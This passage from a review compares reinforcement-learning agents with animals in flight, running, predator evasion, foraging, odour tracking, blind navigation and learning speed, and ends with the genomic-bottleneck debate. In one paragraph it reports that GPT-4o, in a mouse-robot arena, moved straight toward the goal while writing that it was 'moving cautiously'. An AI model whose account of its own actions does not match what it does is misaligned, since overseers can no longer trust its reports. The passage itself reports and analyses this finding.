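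The agent did more than memorize recordings, since it also followed 56 flights and 3,200 walks that were not in its training data. During sharp turns in the air, its body rotated much as a real fly's does. But the steering commands in these tests came from a real fly's path. The designers also supplied a fixed wing-beat rhythm, which the network only adjusted. Both real flies and the model needed only small changes to their usual wing beat to accelerate strongly, so the built-in rhythm probably accounts for much of the agent's ability to fly.

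In a later stage, the simulated fly had no recording to copy. Vaxenburg and colleagues froze the flight network and used RL to train a vision network and a higher-level controller to steer it. The fly had to hold a set height and speed while flying over bumpy ground or through a winding trench, using small greyscale images from two simulated eyes. It learned both tasks, but its basic ability to stay in the air still came from imitation.

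Researchers have followed a similar course with rats. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) describes a network that learned to solve four tasks by controlling a simulated rodent's body. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues instead used RL to train a virtual rat to imitate freely moving real rats. They then compared the network's activity with recordings from the real rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum, two brain regions that help control movement.

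The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any feature of the rats' movements did. Aldarondo and colleagues think this is because both brain regions perform *inverse dynamics*, the calculation of the forces that will produce a desired movement. For example, a rat needs different forces to raise its paw the same distance when it is standing still and when it is turning. A network that controls a body with weight has to calculate these forces, which a record of the paw's position doesn't include.

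The researchers rewarded the network for matching the rats' movements, not their brain activity, so the resemblance in brain activity is a finding, while the similar movement is what the network was trained to produce. This resemblance goes beyond the neural alignment of the meadow agents, which concerned vision. But the study can't show whether a network that developed its own way of moving would resemble the brain as closely.

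The network's internal variability also predicted how neural variability differed between behaviours. Aldarondo and colleagues connect this to the control-theory principle that a good controller corrects only the errors that affect the task. In *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported that a software bug had caused them to exclude many usable neurons. The corrected analysis included 2,654 neurons from the striatum instead of 1,249, and 1,177 from the motor cortex instead of 843, and the conclusions stayed the same.

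### Are robots' bodies holding them back?

A real machine may fall short of an animal because of its body, however well it has learned to control it. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, examined this possibility for running. They judged whole runners by their *range*, the distance they can cover on their own energy supply, their *agility*, which includes speed, jumping and turning, and their *robustness*, how well they maintain both when their bodies or surroundings change. Animals were ahead on all three. Burden and colleagues then compared the parts:

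| Part | Where animals lead | Where machines lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries | batteries deliver more sustained power for their weight |
| Frame | bone has a fine structure that resists cracks | carbon fibre is three to five times as stiff for its weight, and about ten times as strong |
| Actuation | muscle has two to five times the torque of an ungeared motor of the same weight | motors have at least ten times the peak power of muscle for their weight |
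| Sensing | a person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors | strain gauges can detect much smaller changes |
| Control | brains have far more neurons and connections | signals in a cable arrive at least 1,000 times sooner than in a nerve |

Some of the animals' advantages are easy to reduce. With suitable gears and springs, motors can match muscle for torque in robots the size of vertebrates. Burden and colleagues therefore doubt that the parts explain most of the gap. They imagine a runner that combines the best parts of animals and robots, such as carbon-fibre bones, body fat for fuel and a huge artificial brain. They suspect that it would not be as agile or robust as a real animal, even in a simulation where its frame never broke and it had perfect information.

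"Why animals can outrun robots" concludes that the main obstacle is integration, or making good parts work well together. One part can limit another, as when a bigger battery makes a leg carry more weight, and some effects appear only once the parts are connected. There are also too many combinations to try, since ten options for each of five parts make 100,000 designs, and each design needs its own controller. The reasoning is plausible, but it proceeds by elimination, and it uses a thought experiment to rule out the individual parts as the main obstacle.

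The simulated fly is a partial test of that suspicion. With idealised motors in place of muscles, it closely reproduced a real fly's turns, which suggests that a simulated body can achieve some of an animal's agility if it is trained to imitate recorded movements. The result doesn't show that the simulated fly is robust, because matching a recorded flight doesn't require coping with a torn wing or a gust of wind.

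Ace fits the argument about integration better. Its designers attribute its success to the combination of fast sensing, learned control and a predictable arm. Dürr says that earlier table tennis robots often used good cameras and standard arms but did little to optimise either. RL finds a controller for an existing body. Natural selection altered bodies and nervous systems together, and Ace's engineers did the equivalent by hand, fitting lighter parts and stronger motors between rounds of training.

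The 2024 review by Burden and colleagues found that legged robots were approaching the speed of similarly sized animals on regular ground, but that animals were still faster. Robots have since overtaken people over a half-marathon on a road. In April 2026, robots outran the human runners in a race of that length in Beijing, Onmanorama reports, and one humanoid beat the human record time, according to SlashGear.

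The race is a weaker challenge to the rest of the review's argument. A fast finish demonstrates range in the review's sense only if the robot ran the whole race on the battery charge it started with. Ranger, an earlier walking robot, had already covered 65 kilometres on one charge, using half as much energy for its weight as a walking person, but on a smooth track, where a small rock could have made it fall. Kaushik Jayaram, who co-wrote the review, told CU Boulder (2024) that the disappointing gap was in "locomotion in natural environments", which a road race doesn't measure.

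We also can't tell from the finishing time whether the robot learned to run through RL, nor whether it navigated the course by itself. A race over mud, loose stones and fallen branches would be closer to the conditions in which animals evolved, especially if the organisers added a heavy load halfway or disabled a joint. Rhinoceros beetles can carry 30 times their own weight without tiring, and many insects and lizards shed a leg or tail to distract a predator and then run away without it.

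## Do trained agents forage, navigate and avoid danger as animals do?

Besides running fast, an animal has to avoid predators and decide where to go, when to stay hidden and how to find food again. An agent may make these choices quite differently than an animal does, even if it reaches the goal just as often.

### Mice, agents and a pursuing robot

Han and colleagues compared mice and agents in an arena described in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024). To reach water, eight thirsty mice had to cross a hexagonal space with obstacles while a mobile robot hunted them. The robot headed for the last place it had seen the mouse. When it lost sight of the mouse, it went to a random spot outside its view. If it came within 27.5 centimetres of the mouse, it fired a blast of air.

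The agents did the same task in simulation but received ten numbers instead of an image. These included the agent's position, its distance from the goal and, when the robot was in view, the robot's position. At each step, which stood for a quarter of a second, the agent either chose a point to move to or waited. It gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 if the robot caught it. The main algorithm, TDMPC-2, learns a world model (a model of how the environment changes) and uses it to compare moves three steps ahead. The table also includes a version of this agent that Han and colleagues modified to behave more like a mouse.

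| Measure | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% | not reported |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% | not reported |
| Paths that mostly followed a wall | about 70% | 0% | not reported |
| Attempts that began with waiting | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per attempt | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

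The mice and the standard agent had similar success rates, but the agent went almost straight to the goal, while the mice hugged the walls and paused where they couldn't see the robot. Lai and colleagues had already found that mice paused more when the robot and obstacles were present. During these pauses the mice peeked around obstacles, and they also lured the robot towards them to make their escape easier. Two other RL algorithms, both without a world model, learned routes as direct as TDMPC-2's, so the difference between the mice and the agent isn't specific to one algorithm.

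The difference in the area visited may arise partly because Han and colleagues compared eight mice with only the best-performing version of each agent. If the 77 per cent combines all eight mice, and each had its own favourite route, a typical mouse covered less than 77 per cent of the area.

### Making the agent more cautious

Han and colleagues made two changes to the agent's learning. TDMPC-2 learns by repeatedly sampling from a store of past experiences. In the modified version, the program multiplies the reward of a bad experience by 200 whenever it draws one. They also tried filling half of each sample with bad experiences, which worked best in short tests, but the longer experiments relied mainly on the multiplication. Multiplying the rewards made the agent's paths more varied and brought them closer to the walls, but the agent still didn't wait at the entrance.

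The other change penalises situations in which the agent's choice of action matters a great deal. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The agent normally learns by moving this estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. Han and colleagues subtract a penalty from that value:

$$r_t + \gamma\Bigl(Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_a\bigl[Q(s_{t+1},a)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

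Suppose the agent is in the open near the robot, and its three possible moves have values of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.7. Their variance is about 0.43, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.085. Behind an obstacle the values might be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for a penalty of 0.001. The agent therefore learns to avoid places where a wrong move would be much worse than the best one. Han and colleagues call this variance uncertainty, though a large spread between actions doesn't mean that the agent is unsure of any of their values. Their program also includes disagreement among five separate value networks, which is closer to uncertainty in the ordinary sense.

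The researchers also tried a published method that rewards agents for keeping their surroundings predictable. The agents didn't learn to wait, perhaps because the method discourages every surprising change, including an escape from danger to safety.

With both changes, the agent waited about as often as the mice and took about as long. The 86.1 per cent overlap measures only whether mice and agents visited the same places, not how often or in what way. The modified agent still used the centre of the arena more than the mice did. Training was also unstable, and the cautious behaviour appeared only under particular settings.

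Han and colleagues trained two modified agents, with penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and collected data from both to compare with mice. They warn that averaging several runs can make exploration look broader than it was in any one of them. If the 86.1 per cent overlap was calculated from both agents together, some of the increase may have come from combining them.

### Self-preservation or the reward?

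The agents' risk-taking may simply be the best strategy under the reward they were given, though Han and colleagues attribute it to the lack of an instinct for self-preservation. The training did not treat capture as death. The penalty for capture was exactly as large as the reward for reaching the goal, which Han and colleagues justify on the grounds that a drink of water and a blast of air are both fairly mild. With those rewards, a direct path may be the best choice.

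A small example shows how the penalty affects the best route. Suppose an attempt takes *n* steps and ends either at the goal, for a reward of 1, or in capture, for a penalty of *C*. If the probability of capture is *p*, the expected return is

$$V = \gamma^n\bigl[(1-p) - pC\bigr]$$

The experiment used a discount factor of 0.995. As an example, a direct route might take 7 steps with a 5 per cent risk of capture, while a route along the wall might take 14 steps with a 4 per cent risk. The lengths are close to the averages for the standard agent and the mice, but the risks are invented.

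| Penalty for capture | Direct route | Wall route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.869 | 0.858 | direct |
| 10 | 0.434 | 0.522 | wall |
| 200 | −8.74 | −6.56 | stay in a safe place, if there is one |

The direct route is the best choice until the penalty reaches about 2, when the wall becomes better. An agent that takes the direct route at a penalty of 1 isn't being reckless, because the wall's extra safety isn't worth the delay.

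However, the same formula suggests that the low penalty can't be the whole explanation. With a discount factor of 0.995, seven extra steps reduce the value of the prize by only about 3.5 per cent. The standard agent failed in about 20 per cent of its attempts. If all those failures were captures, a 14-step route would have been worth taking if it cut the risk of capture below 18.9 per cent. At the mice's success rate of 86 per cent, the longer route would have been worth 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the direct one. So if caution had protected the agent as well as it seems to have protected the mice, the longer route would have been worth more even under the published reward.

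Perhaps caution didn't help in the simulation. The robot searches at random when it loses sight of the agent, so a longer trip gives it more chances to find the agent. The agent's ten inputs also don't include where it last saw the robot, which makes peeking less useful. Or a safer route may have existed that training failed to find. Han and colleagues also trained agents on recordings of the mice, and one of these agents reproduced both the waiting and the paths. They don't report how often the robot caught it, which would help tell these explanations apart.

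The mice also had motives that the simulation omitted. Eilam (2004), in *Locomotor activity in common spiny mice (Acomys cahirinuse)*, observed a different kind of mouse in lit and dark arenas, with and without stones. The animals stayed mainly along the walls in the light but used the centre more in the dark, and adding stones also drew them away from the walls. If laboratory mice have similar habits, much of their wall-following may be a general dislike of bright, open spaces and not a response to the robot. The agent received no penalty for crossing open ground. Pausing is better evidence of a response to danger, given what Lai and colleagues observed.

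The remedy supports the objection to the reward. Multiplying the penalty by 200 during learning is nearly the same as setting it at 200 from the start, so the agent became more mouse-like partly because its reward had changed. At that penalty, a trip is worth making only if the risk of capture is below about one in 200, yet the modified agent still made the trip. Either it had become very good at avoiding the robot or its value estimates didn't fully reflect the penalty, and we can't tell which without its success rate.

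Han and colleagues present the multiplication as an imitation of trauma, but this is only an analogy, since they did not compare brain activity. Another study, *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach*, describes a similar conflict in rats that had to pass an attacking robot to reach food. The rats' hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering places, represented places to avoid as well as places to approach.

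The experiment also included a language model, GPT-4o, which received a picture of the arena and a written description of the task. It headed for the goal with little apparent caution, even while writing that it was "moving cautiously". Han and colleagues suggest that language models may lack something like anxiety or fear. The evidence for this is thin, because cost limited the number of trials and the prompt wasn't as neutral as they believed. They asked for a move at every step, gave a sample answer that moved towards the goal, and didn't mention waiting or the consequences of capture.

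### Foraging when death ends the reward

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, where an agent loses all future reward when it dies and so has more reason to avoid predators. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 section at a time. Cows provide food, but they wander and run out in places, so the agent must move on and come back later. Lakes provide water, and predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent also has to sleep, and it can't move while sleeping.

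The reward at each step depends on the agent's health, food, water and energy:

$$r_t = 0.1\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \operatorname{sign}(x_i - 5)\Bigr)$$

An agent earns 0.5 per step when all four levels are above 5, and 0.3 when one falls below 5. Death carries no explicit penalty, but a healthy agent that dies loses a future return of up to 50, given the discount factor of 0.99 used in training.

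These agents learned to evade predators even though their training didn't treat bad experiences specially. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the agents' ability to injure predators, the agents survived about as long as before, so they had been relying on evasion rather than fighting. They were also somewhat less likely to return to feeding places where they had met predators, although the number of cows and the time since the last visit mattered much more. Animals haven't been tested in ForageWorld, so we can't say whether the agents were as cautious as mice. But ordinary RL can teach an agent to avoid danger if staying alive is valuable to it.

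The agents trained with PPO for 3 billion steps. Early on they mostly stayed near the starting point, but about halfway through they abruptly began to travel much further. The published settings also schedule the removal of most of the network's connections around that time, so learning may not be the only reason for the change.

Trained agents explored each new world in widening loops around the starting point, then returned more directly to feeding places they had found. Mice in a maze also explore broadly before taking direct routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the loops with the paths of ants displaced from their nest and bees leaving their hive for the first time. The drawn paths look similar, but there is no numerical measure of the resemblance. Widening loops are a sensible way to search when food could lie in any direction, so an agent and an ant might arrive at them independently.

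Memory was essential, as agents without a recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The evidence for planning is weaker. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could recover an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future by applying a linear formula to the activity of its 512 recurrent units. They call this planning-like and stress that the agent had no explicit world model.

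But they had trained the network to report its position relative to the start as well as to earn reward. When they removed this extra objective, the formula did no better than chance, so reward alone had not produced the readable code for position. The agents still foraged in much the same way without the extra objective, although they did worse in large worlds.

Predicting an agent's future position from its internal activity doesn't show that the agent has a plan. If it is walking east at one square per step, anyone who knows its direction can guess where it will be in ten steps. It would be stronger evidence if the activity predicted a turn that the agent had no immediate reason to make, or if the agent chose a good detour as soon as an experimenter blocked its usual path. The agents were tested in new layouts but on the same task, so the results also don't show whether they could use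 what they remembered for a different purpose, as some tests in the Animal-AI Environment require.

### Following a smell upwind

A flying insect can follow a smell to its source from far outside visual range. This is difficult because wind breaks the smell into separate puffs, so the insect often smells nothing even when it is on course. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the source of a smell in a two-dimensional simulation. The agent received three numbers, two for the wind relative to its body and one for the strength of the smell at its location. It could turn and move about as fast as a fruit fly. The researchers trained 14 recurrent networks with PPO and analysed the best five.

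When insects catch a smell, they surge upwind, and when they lose it, they fly from side to side across the wind. The agents developed similar behaviour. They moved quickly towards the source when puffs of the smell reached them less than half a second apart, and made large movements, usually across the wind, soon after losing it. After more than about a second without the smell, they spiralled or swung back and forth.

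In an earlier version of the study, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), Singh and colleagues compare the spirals with a search strategy other researchers had proposed, not with recorded insect flights. Surging and crossing the wind match insect behaviour better, but this comparison is also descriptive. The researchers didn't measure how closely the agents' paths followed those of real insects, and they set the boundaries between the three kinds of behaviour by eye.

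The networks' activity also carried information that seems to matter to insects. It reflected the time since the last puff, which was one of the two best predictors of what the agent would do next. Biologists have suggested that moths have an internal clock that tracks this time. The activity also reflected how often the agent had met puffs, averaged over roughly the past two seconds. The frequency of such encounters affects when walking flies turn.

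The direction the agent was facing could also be recovered from the network's activity. Many insects track this direction with a ring-like brain circuit, but Singh and colleagues did not show that their networks contain one. The agent and the insect may therefore encode the same information differently. They could not be compared directly because no one could record substantial brain activity from small insects in free flight.

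Four of the five networks also resembled flies in one detail of timing. Their activity took longer to settle into its "lost" pattern after the agent left the plume than into its "tracking" pattern after the agent entered it. Flies likewise take about twice as long to start crossing the wind after losing a smell as to surge upwind after finding one. No one trained the networks to reproduce this difference.

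The agents needed longer memories when the wind changed direction. In a steady wind, a few recent observations were enough to follow the plume. After the wind turns, the puffs already in the air still lie in a line along the old direction while drifting sideways. The agents tended to fly along this line instead of heading straight into the new wind. Singh and colleagues predict that insects will do the same in shifting winds. An earlier study found no support for the idea that insects aim for the plume's centreline, but it used a steady wind, in which the centreline and the wind point the same way, so the two strategies are hard to distinguish. Confirming the prediction in changing wind would be stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards.

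### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An animal that takes a shortcut it has never used before seems to have some sort of mental map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent would form one if it could neither see nor feel its surroundings. The agent navigated digital copies of real houses, moving a quarter of a metre or turning ten degrees at a time. It received only the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading relative to where it had started. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Nothing in the network's design was specific to maps.

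In houses it had never visited, the blind agent reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of attempts, about as often as an agent with a depth camera, but its paths were less efficient. Wijmans and colleagues score an attempt as 0 if it fails and otherwise as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The blind agent averaged 62.9 per cent and the sighted one 83 per cent. A simple program that walks towards the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46 per cent, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

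The blind agent also spent most of its time near walls, much as the mice did, but fear can't have been the reason, because it had no predator to avoid and was rewarded more for shorter paths. Walls are useful to an agent that can find obstacles only by bumping into them. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths instead of following walls, and failed completely in new houses. The agents in the robot arena knew their exact position and could learn the layout through repetition, which may be another reason they ignored the walls.

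The blind agent had no collision sensor, but it could infer a collision when it tried to move forward and its position hardly changed. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in its memory were enough to determine, with 96 per cent accuracy, whether the last step had caused a collision. An agent without memory almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel on average.

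To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent finish a journey and then copied its memory into another blind agent, which they placed at the starting point. They compare this to an experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's route. The agent with the copied memory also cut out detours, scoring 85 per cent for efficiency. It did equally well travelling from the goal back to the start.

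The copied memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points in the rise from 62.9 to 85 per cent. The researchers had trained the receiving agents separately, and those that started with an empty memory scored about 72 per cent. The benefit is still substantial, and it depended on learning, since a memory produced by leading an untrained network along the same path was no better than an empty one.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the real plan by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. The plans were rough, and the drawing network added some of the detail from what it had learned about houses. For instance, when an agent had walked along one wall, the network often added a parallel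 wall to make a corridor. The agent's memory also left out detours that hadn't helped it reach the goal.

Several animals take shortcuts like the agent's, including blind mole rats, which keep track of their position from their own movements. But an animal's estimate of its position drifts as small errors add up, while the agent's position sensor was exact. Wijmans and colleagues didn't test how well the agent would navigate with noisy movements.

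The researchers argue that maps may be a natural solution to navigation that both evolution and RL can produce. The blind agents show that training on reward can produce something map-like, but they don't show that every good navigator needs a map. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with depth cameras, and they suspect that sight gave those agents easier ways to solve the task. They also left open whether the blind agents' networks contain anything like grid cells, the neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as a mammal moves around. Earlier networks had developed grid-like activity, but only after researchers trained them directly to track their own position.

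## How much experience does each need, and what does evolution supply beforehand?

The foraging agents in ForageWorld trained for 3 billion steps, while the mice in the virtual meadow became experts in about 13 sessions. These figures can't be usefully compared until they are in the same unit, because a step lasts a fraction of a second and a session takes a morning. Raw numbers like these have given RL a reputation for wasting experience.

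### Converting steps into hours

The meadow is the best place to compare how much experience each needs, because mice and agents learned the same task there. Schneider and colleagues report that trained mice usually stopped after 15 to 25 minutes, or 150 to 300 trials. If training sessions were about as long, 13 sessions would total 3.3 to 5.4 hours, or 1,950 to 3,900 trials. The trial count is probably too high, because the earliest sessions had no target.

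Pham and Dao trained their winning network for 1.4 million steps, added the gating, and continued for another 350,000. Each step is one decision. Neither they nor the training guide on the Mouse vs. AI website gives the number of decisions per second, but the penalty of one point per action offers a clue. When Pham and Dao added recurrent memory to a trained network, its return collapsed to about −50 and stayed there. An agent that never reached the target would score −50 if it made 50 decisions in each five-second trial, or ten per second. At that rate,

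$$\frac{1{,}750{,}000}{10} = 175{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 49 \text{ hours}, \qquad \frac{1{,}750{,}000}{50} = 35{,}000 \text{ trials}$$

The real number of trials must be higher, since a successful trial ends early. By this estimate, the agent practiced for 9 to 15 times as many hours as a mouse, a much smaller difference than "13 against 1.75 million" suggests.

The difference in training time may also arise because the counts stop at different success rates. The mice's 13 sessions end when they succeed in 70 per cent of trials, whereas Pham and Dao kept training until their agent succeeded in about 95 per cent. Their entries for the neural part of the competition are a closer comparison. The rules admitted a network to that part only if it reached the target in more than half of its trials at full distance, and one of their ranked entries had trained for 60,000 steps, or 1.7 hours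 at ten decisions per second. Seven of their nine deep networks had trained for 375,000 steps or fewer, about ten hours at most, and most of the nine scored between 89 and 91 per cent on robustness.

So an agent may need about as much practice as a mouse to reach roughly the mouse's standard on this task. This conclusion is tentative because the step rate is an inference and Pham and Dao don't report when any network first passed 70 per cent. The mice and the agent also had different things to learn. The mice could already see, but they had to get used to the apparatus and learn that a click meant water. The agent could move from the start but had to learn to see.

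### Ten drops of water in a labyrinth

Mice learn much faster when the task resembles something they do anyway. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a cage to a dark labyrinth and left each mouse alone in the setup for seven hours. Every route forked six times, which made 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end had a water port that gave a drop and then shut off for 90 seconds.

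All ten mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drops they could travel to it efficiently, and late in the night about three quarters of their trips from the entrance had no wrong turns. At each of the six junctions, a mouse could take either of two corridors or turn back, so a perfect trip is one of $3^6 = 729$ possible sequences, and identifying it takes $\log_2 729 \approx 9.5$ bits. In a standard laboratory task, a mouse typically needs thousands of trials to learn a single left-or-right choice, which is one bit. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore estimate that the mice learned in the labyrinth at 1,000 times the usual rate.

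That figure counts only rewards, which were a small part of what the mouse experienced. The mouse made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour and spent 84 per cent of its time in the labyrinth exploring. A count of an RL agent's steps would include all of this. The mice still learned quickly when measured in decisions, within an hour or so, but the factor of 1,000 doesn't apply to a comparison with agents.

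The mice learned some things without any reward. On their first trip, without having practised on shorter ones, most mice went all the way to a dead end and then walked straight home, usually by a different route. When the experimenters rotated the labyrinth by 180 degrees, so that any marks on the floor pointed to the wrong place, three of four experienced mice still went to the water first, so they weren't simply following a scent trail.

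The mice also explored more efficiently than chance would allow. Rosenberg and colleagues define the efficiency of exploration as

$$E = \frac{32}{N_{32}}$$

where $N_{32}$ is the number of visits to dead ends that an explorer makes before it has seen half of them. A perfect explorer never repeats a visit, so its efficiency is 1. One mouse needed 76 visits, for an efficiency of 0.42, and a program that turned at random scored 0.23.

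Much of the mice's advantage came from simple habits. They preferred to go forward instead of back, to alternate left and right turns, and to leave a straight corridor when a branch appeared. A random walker with these habits, described by just four numbers, reached about 87 per cent of the mice's efficiency, compared with 60 per cent for one without them. The habits varied by only about 3 per cent between animals, whether or not they were thirsty. The mice seem to have had these habits before the experiment, though they may have learned them in their cages rather than inherited them. An RL agent with random weights has no such habits and must learn them from experience.

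Mice need days to master some mazes. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took 3 to 18 days to settle on the best route through a maze with several correct paths. Mice that explored more at the start took fewer days.

### People and programs in the same labyrinth

Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, built a virtual version of the labyrinth for people and AI agents. The people could see only a square and a half ahead, and no one told them where the rewards were. They collected an average of 16.4 rewards in an hour, compared with 18.6 for the mice. About 30 per cent of each species improved suddenly, as if they had grasped the layout.

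This near tie between people and mice is surprising because people learn left-or-right laboratory tasks in seconds, while mice take days. The gap in learning efficiency between the two species therefore depends on the task. Prior knowledge also slowed some people down, because they followed the walls, a trick they remembered for solving mazes.

The AI agents were a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns by RL to estimate the value of each possible action, and o1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. At first they sensed only the four neighbouring squares, and neither collected any rewards. The DQN was almost bound to fail because the junctions look alike and a standard DQN has no memory to tell them apart, whereas a mouse in the dark can keep track of its movements.

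When Guimarães and colleagues then added the agent's coordinates and heading to its input, the DQN learned the best path after 100,000 steps. People in the virtual labyrinth moved at 1.5 squares per second, so 100,000 moves would take them about 18.5 hours, if the squares in the two versions are equivalent. The DQN thus needed far more practice than a person or a mouse, but it completed that practice in one minute on a single graphics processor. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, which took about seven hours and cost $15. Much stronger language models have since appeared, and this result is weak evidence of what they could do.

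RL also has better algorithms than the DQN. Guimarães and colleagues acknowledge that some could solve the virtual labyrinth easily by exploiting its grid structure. One is Dyna, which learns a model of its environment and practises in it. Mice may do something similar. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) tested mice in a reconfigurable labyrinth. Its computational modelling suggests that mice do much of their learning before the first reward, as they build a model of their surroundings. If so, part of the gap between mouse and DQN comes from how each learns, and better RL algorithms could narrow it without help from evolution.

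### Giving a newborn and a network the same past

An adult mouse's past experience is hard to reproduce for an artificial agent, so some researchers start with newborn animals, which have almost none. In *controlled rearing*, experimenters raise an animal from birth in a chamber where they control everything it sees. Justin Wood's research group raises newborn chicks this way and gives artificial agents the same visual experience.

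Suppose a chick grows up in a chamber where it sees a single object from a narrow range of angles, and then has to recognise it from a new one. Experimenters build a virtual copy of the chamber, record what an agent sees as it moves around inside, and train a network on those images. If the network also recognises the object from the new angle, the chick's success doesn't require more inherited knowledge of objects than the network's design contains. If the network fails, the chick may have inherited something useful, or the network may have the wrong learning rule.

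Training a network on the same images a chick sees doesn't fully reproduce the chick's experience. A chick influences what it sees by deciding where to walk and look. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* argues that most networks used as models of the mind are disembodied and passive, which prevents a direct comparison with animals. An agent that moves through the chamber partly fixes this. A network can also go over the same recorded images hundreds of times, while the chick lives through each moment once.

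The starting points remain unequal too. A chick hatches with working eyes and a brain whose large-scale structure is mostly in place. A convolutional network starts with random weights, but its designers have built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the image. A match between the two would therefore be evidence about how much a learner can do with little experience from a given starting point, but it wouldn't show that either one began without built-in structure.

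### Why a genome cannot list a brain's connections

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that an animal's starting point matters more than its learning, because animals become competent too soon for clever learning algorithms to explain most of their behaviour. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. His best example is the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of different lengths and complexity, and pups raised by foster parents of another species still dig like their biological parents.

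Zador compares two imagined species to show why selection would favour innate abilities. One performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally capable, the first species has the advantage because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning is more useful when conditions change too fast for the genome to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

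The genome can't do this by storing a wiring diagram, at least in a large brain. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with at least $10^3$ connections, or $10^{14}$ connections in total. To name the target of one connection, a list has to pick out one neuron among $10^{11}$, which takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. The complete list therefore needs

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

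The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which means the genome holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or three quarters of a gigabyte. A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit (Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude). It would still be far too long if the brain had a thousand times fewer connections.

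A genome can specify all the wiring of a small enough brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and listing the target of each connection would take about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. Its wiring is nearly the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

Larger genomes must contain rules for growing a brain, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which can wire any number of neurons in a grid. Zador calls this compression the *genomic bottleneck*. He suspects it is useful as well as unavoidable, because a short rule can't encode accidental details of the past and so is more likely to work in new conditions. The human genome could have been larger, since the lungfish genome is more than 40 times its size.

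By this sum, a genome cannot hold a complete list of the brain's connections, but it could still hold a complete skill. The network that won the robustness half of the mouse competition has about 1.4 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 45 million bits, less than 1 per cent of what a human-sized genome can hold. A genome has many other things to specify, but a skill like finding a grey object in a meadow could fit without any compression.

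In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, restate the problem in terms of artificial networks so that they can study it quantitatively. They ask how a short description can produce a large network that works well with minimal training, rather than how a genome makes a brain. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. If a small formula with 100 adjustable numbers calculates each weight from the positions of the two units it connects, the description is 10,000 times shorter than a list of the weights. The question is how much of the network's skill survives this compression. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also addresses the problem, and treats the wiring rules as what evolves. It notes that researchers have not yet managed to use simulated evolution to discover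 powerful network designs systematically.

### The brain as a general learner

The case against Zador also relies on the limited size of the genome. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* reasons that such a small genome can't contain ready-made programs for vision, planning and language. On this view, the genome supplies a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. One side concludes from the genome's size that it must contain compact rules for behaviour, and the other that it must contain compact rules for learning, but the size is compatible with both.

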